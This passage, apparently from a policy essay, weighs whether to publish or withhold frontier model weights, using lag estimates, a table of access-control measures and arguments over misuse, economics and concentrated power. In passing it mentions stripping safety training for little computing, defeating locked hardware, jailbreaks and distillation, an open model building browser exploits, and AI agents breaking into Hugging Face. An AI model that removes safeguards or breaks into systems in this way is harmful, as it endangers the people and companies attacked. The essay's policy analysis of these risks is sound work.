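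The comparison is also hard to make for a single release. Other open models did about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on practical biology, but Zhang notes that OpenAI still concluded in its report that releasing gpt-oss could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk.

How long a model stays unmatched depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on an index combining many tests, then found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't clearly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the estimate rose to six months.

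Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer than its estimate of four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable models, so the index can't include them. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months.

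For computer security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that open models lag closed ones by six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. In its tests GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible because two closed models released in April, after the ones GLM-5.2 matched, showed some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen.

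If a frontier developer keeps its weights private, perhaps four to eight months pass before people can download an equally good model. That may be long enough for a software company to fix the flaws the model can find, but it is much too short to develop most vaccines. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

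These estimates describe a period in which several companies kept publishing strong models. If those companies stopped, a single developer's restraint would cause a longer delay. If our developer would otherwise have published the best open model, its decision not to publish changes the lag.

### The developer's choice

Suppose our developer's trillion-parameter model is at the frontier and is better than any open model at finding software flaws. The developer wants customers to use it to write programs and analyse scans, but not to break into computers. The developer's main worry is criminal gangs that can't afford to train such a model themselves. No equivalent is available for download, and nearly all the customers need only the model's answers, not its weights.

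Hosting is the cheapest measure that would seriously hinder a gang. If the developer published the weights, safety training would offer little protection. Even if the developer had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, a gang could put the knowledge back with about $3,750 of computing, by the earlier estimate. Locked copies would depend on hardware that researchers have defeated with $159 in parts. A gang can still look for jailbreaks in a hosted model, but the developer can close the gang's accounts and repair the safeguards.

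Hosting also requires the developer to prevent theft, for example by limiting how many employees can read the weights. The risk of theft is hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but thieves don't usually disclose their thefts, and companies may not notice them.

The developer would have evidence of failure if jailbreaks kept working after repairs, if investigators traced break-ins to its accounts, or if thousands of accounts began to behave alike, which suggests distillation. It should also compare its model with the best open one every month, because hosting does less good as the gap closes. Good results on safety tests alone wouldn't justify publishing sooner. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that such tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show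 that it is safe".

If people can already download an equally capable model, publishing the weights becomes the better choice. The gangs would use the model that is already available, and hosting would mainly inconvenience honest users who want to run the developer's model themselves. A developer whose best model is a year behind the frontier is probably in this position and could publish it after checking that it has no dangerous skill that existing open models lack.

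### The measures side by side

| Measure | Who runs the check | What it stops | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies, vetted recipients | The source, before each release | Applicants it can identify as risky | Fewer people benefit | Routine |
| Hosted access | The developer | Editing the safeguards, and use after a ban | Customers send in their data and depend on the host | Routine, but jailbreaks and distillation continue |
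| Supervised research environment | The data owner | Taking raw records away | Staff to check results | Routine, but only as good as its checkpoint |
| Federated learning | Each data owner | Pooling raw data | Each owner receives the model | Practical for small models |
| Secure enclave in a guarded building | The processor | Reading the data, or swapping the program | 4–8% of throughput on an H100 | On sale, but open to physical attack |
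| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody, since the operator can't read the data | Reading the data | Around 5,000 times slower | Practical for small computations |
| Removable modules | Whoever holds the model | Continued use by an honest developer | Some accuracy | Research models |
| Live answers from each source | The source | New answers after it withdraws | Delay, and users can store old answers | Early trials |
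| Locked copy on the customer's machine | The processor, in the customer's building | Copying by customers who can't attack it | Special hardware, less freedom to modify | Weak against a skilled customer |
| Filtered training data | Nobody, since the knowledge is missing | Misuse by people who can't retrain the model or supply the knowledge | Honest users lose the knowledge too | Works for some broad subjects |
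| Contracts, tracing and deletion orders | Courts and regulators, afterwards | Misuse by companies they can reach | Years of litigation | Routine, but weak against thieves |

In most of the routine measures, the source does the checking on its own premises.

### What open weights are worth to other people

Our developer has so far considered only misuse and its own customers. When nobody can download a model, many other people lose something too.

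When a model's weights are withheld, researchers lose the chance to study it closely. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few universities could build one. With the weights, outsiders can look for flaws, reproduce each other's experiments, and adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. Whoever hosts the model could let researchers do some of this, but would decide who gets access and could refuse a critic.

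The economic benefits of open weights are hard to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy, so it drew on related research, including an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That estimate is weak evidence about open-weight models, because much open-source software runs on an ordinary laptop, while few people have the hardware to run Kimi K3. The paper also counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, which shows that many people build on open weights but not how much anyone gains from doing so.

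The gain in privacy is easier to see, since a hospital with its own copy of a model can keep its scans at home.

Open weights also lower prices. Any company with enough servers can offer the same open model, so customers can leave a host that charges too much. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing, and that Chinese models are popular mainly because they are cheap. A closed model has no rival hosts, though other closed models still compete with it.

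Users of open models don't depend on one host, but many now depend on a few Chinese developers for new models. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke describes start-ups and research institutions around the world that have turned to these models as an alternative to Silicon Valley's. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls that could restrict them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds including two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 exceeds, and a place among the world's top ten models. The controls would not cover access over a network. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, and the final rules may differ.

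China could prevent K3's successor from leaving the country, but it couldn't recall K3, so users could keep the copies they have. Khawam (2026) argues more generally in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

### The harm they have enabled

Evidence of harm is thin as well. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking this as evidence of safety because the models' abilities were growing fast. Misuse is also hard to count reliably because developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The Chinese army researchers' ChatBIT is a documented case of forbidden use, but nobody has shown that it hurt anyone.

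There is better evidence of what criminals could do. Epoch reported in October 2026 that it had used the open model GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update, and each fix gives a clue to the flaw it repairs. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. A host might have noticed or refused these requests, but nobody can do so for a downloaded model. Browser makers can respond by delivering updates sooner, which would also help against closed models and human attackers.

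Keeping weights private doesn't prevent every harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's, and Hugging Face used an open model to investigate. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Zhang adds that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to guard every route.

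Delangue's argument fits well-staffed defenders such as his own company. New models may make things worse for hospitals, at least until somebody builds the defences into products they can buy.

### Restricting the most capable weights

Toh and Jain propose tiered access to model weights. They would publish weights freely for models meant for learning, control access to research models more tightly as their abilities grow, and never publish the weights of frontier models. They would rate each model on its abilities, how independently it can act, how dangerous its field is, and its purpose and safety record, and the strictest rating would set its tier. They want independent bodies to define the tiers, because developers now judge their own models.

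One argument for withholding model weights is that a safety test covers only the version the developer tested. People who download the model can retrain it, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the result before using it. This seems right, and it is a good reason to test open models with their safeguards removed. It doesn't by itself justify withholding a model that remains harmless after these changes.

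By 3 August 2026, more than 270 organisations had signed an industry letter opposing early restrictions on open-weight models, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Some signatories, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, have a commercial interest. But Anthropic, which sells hosted access, also opposes blanket bans, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports. Much of the current disagreement is therefore about the few most capable models.

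The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe to publish.

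A schedule fits the evidence on lag quite well. If a developer can withhold a model for only four to eight months before others match it, promising to reconsider after that time gives up little protection and tells users when they might get the weights. But the promise should depend on a new evaluation, because the model's most dangerous skill may be the one that others are slowest to match.

### Concentrated power and the case for free copying

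Some people object to any control over copies, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make and takes nothing away from anyone else's. Each restriction therefore keeps out some people who could have benefited without harming anyone. Wikipedia is useful partly because anyone may copy and adapt it. If every use of every source required permission, people with little money or few connections would probably lose the most.

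Tools for controlling copies can also stay in use after the purpose that justified them has ended, or be used for other purposes. A company could use an enclave to protect patients' data, but it could also use one to keep customers from discovering that its model discriminates against them.

If only a few companies hold the most capable models, those companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and governments can pressure the companies. When the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5, everybody lost access. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that damage to innovation and liberty is a greater risk at present than the security risks of open models. It also argues that open models can prevent a top-down system in which a government could interfere with people's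 access to information.

Publishing weights spreads this power less widely than it might seem, because most people who want to use Kimi K3 have to pay a company that can run it. Having several such companies to choose from is better than having one supplier, but the owners of large data centres remain powerful. Publication also gives the same abilities to gangs, which no voter or regulator can hold to account.

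Restrictions are easier to defend when somebody other than the developer decides on them, publishes the reasons and has to renew them. Toh and Jain's independent bodies would take some power away from companies, but these bodies would also be powerful. A government that controlled one could use safety as a pretext for keeping its rivals or critics away from the best models. An expiry date on each restriction would help, since the government would have to defend its decision again within months.

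The case for free copying is much weaker for the hospital's scans than for the developer's weights. A patient who agreed to a scan to find a tumour didn't agree to share it with everyone, and an insurer's copy can harm that patient even though the hospital still has its own. The weights hold mostly general abilities that millions of people could use, so the developer should give the public a better reason for withholding them than avoiding competition.
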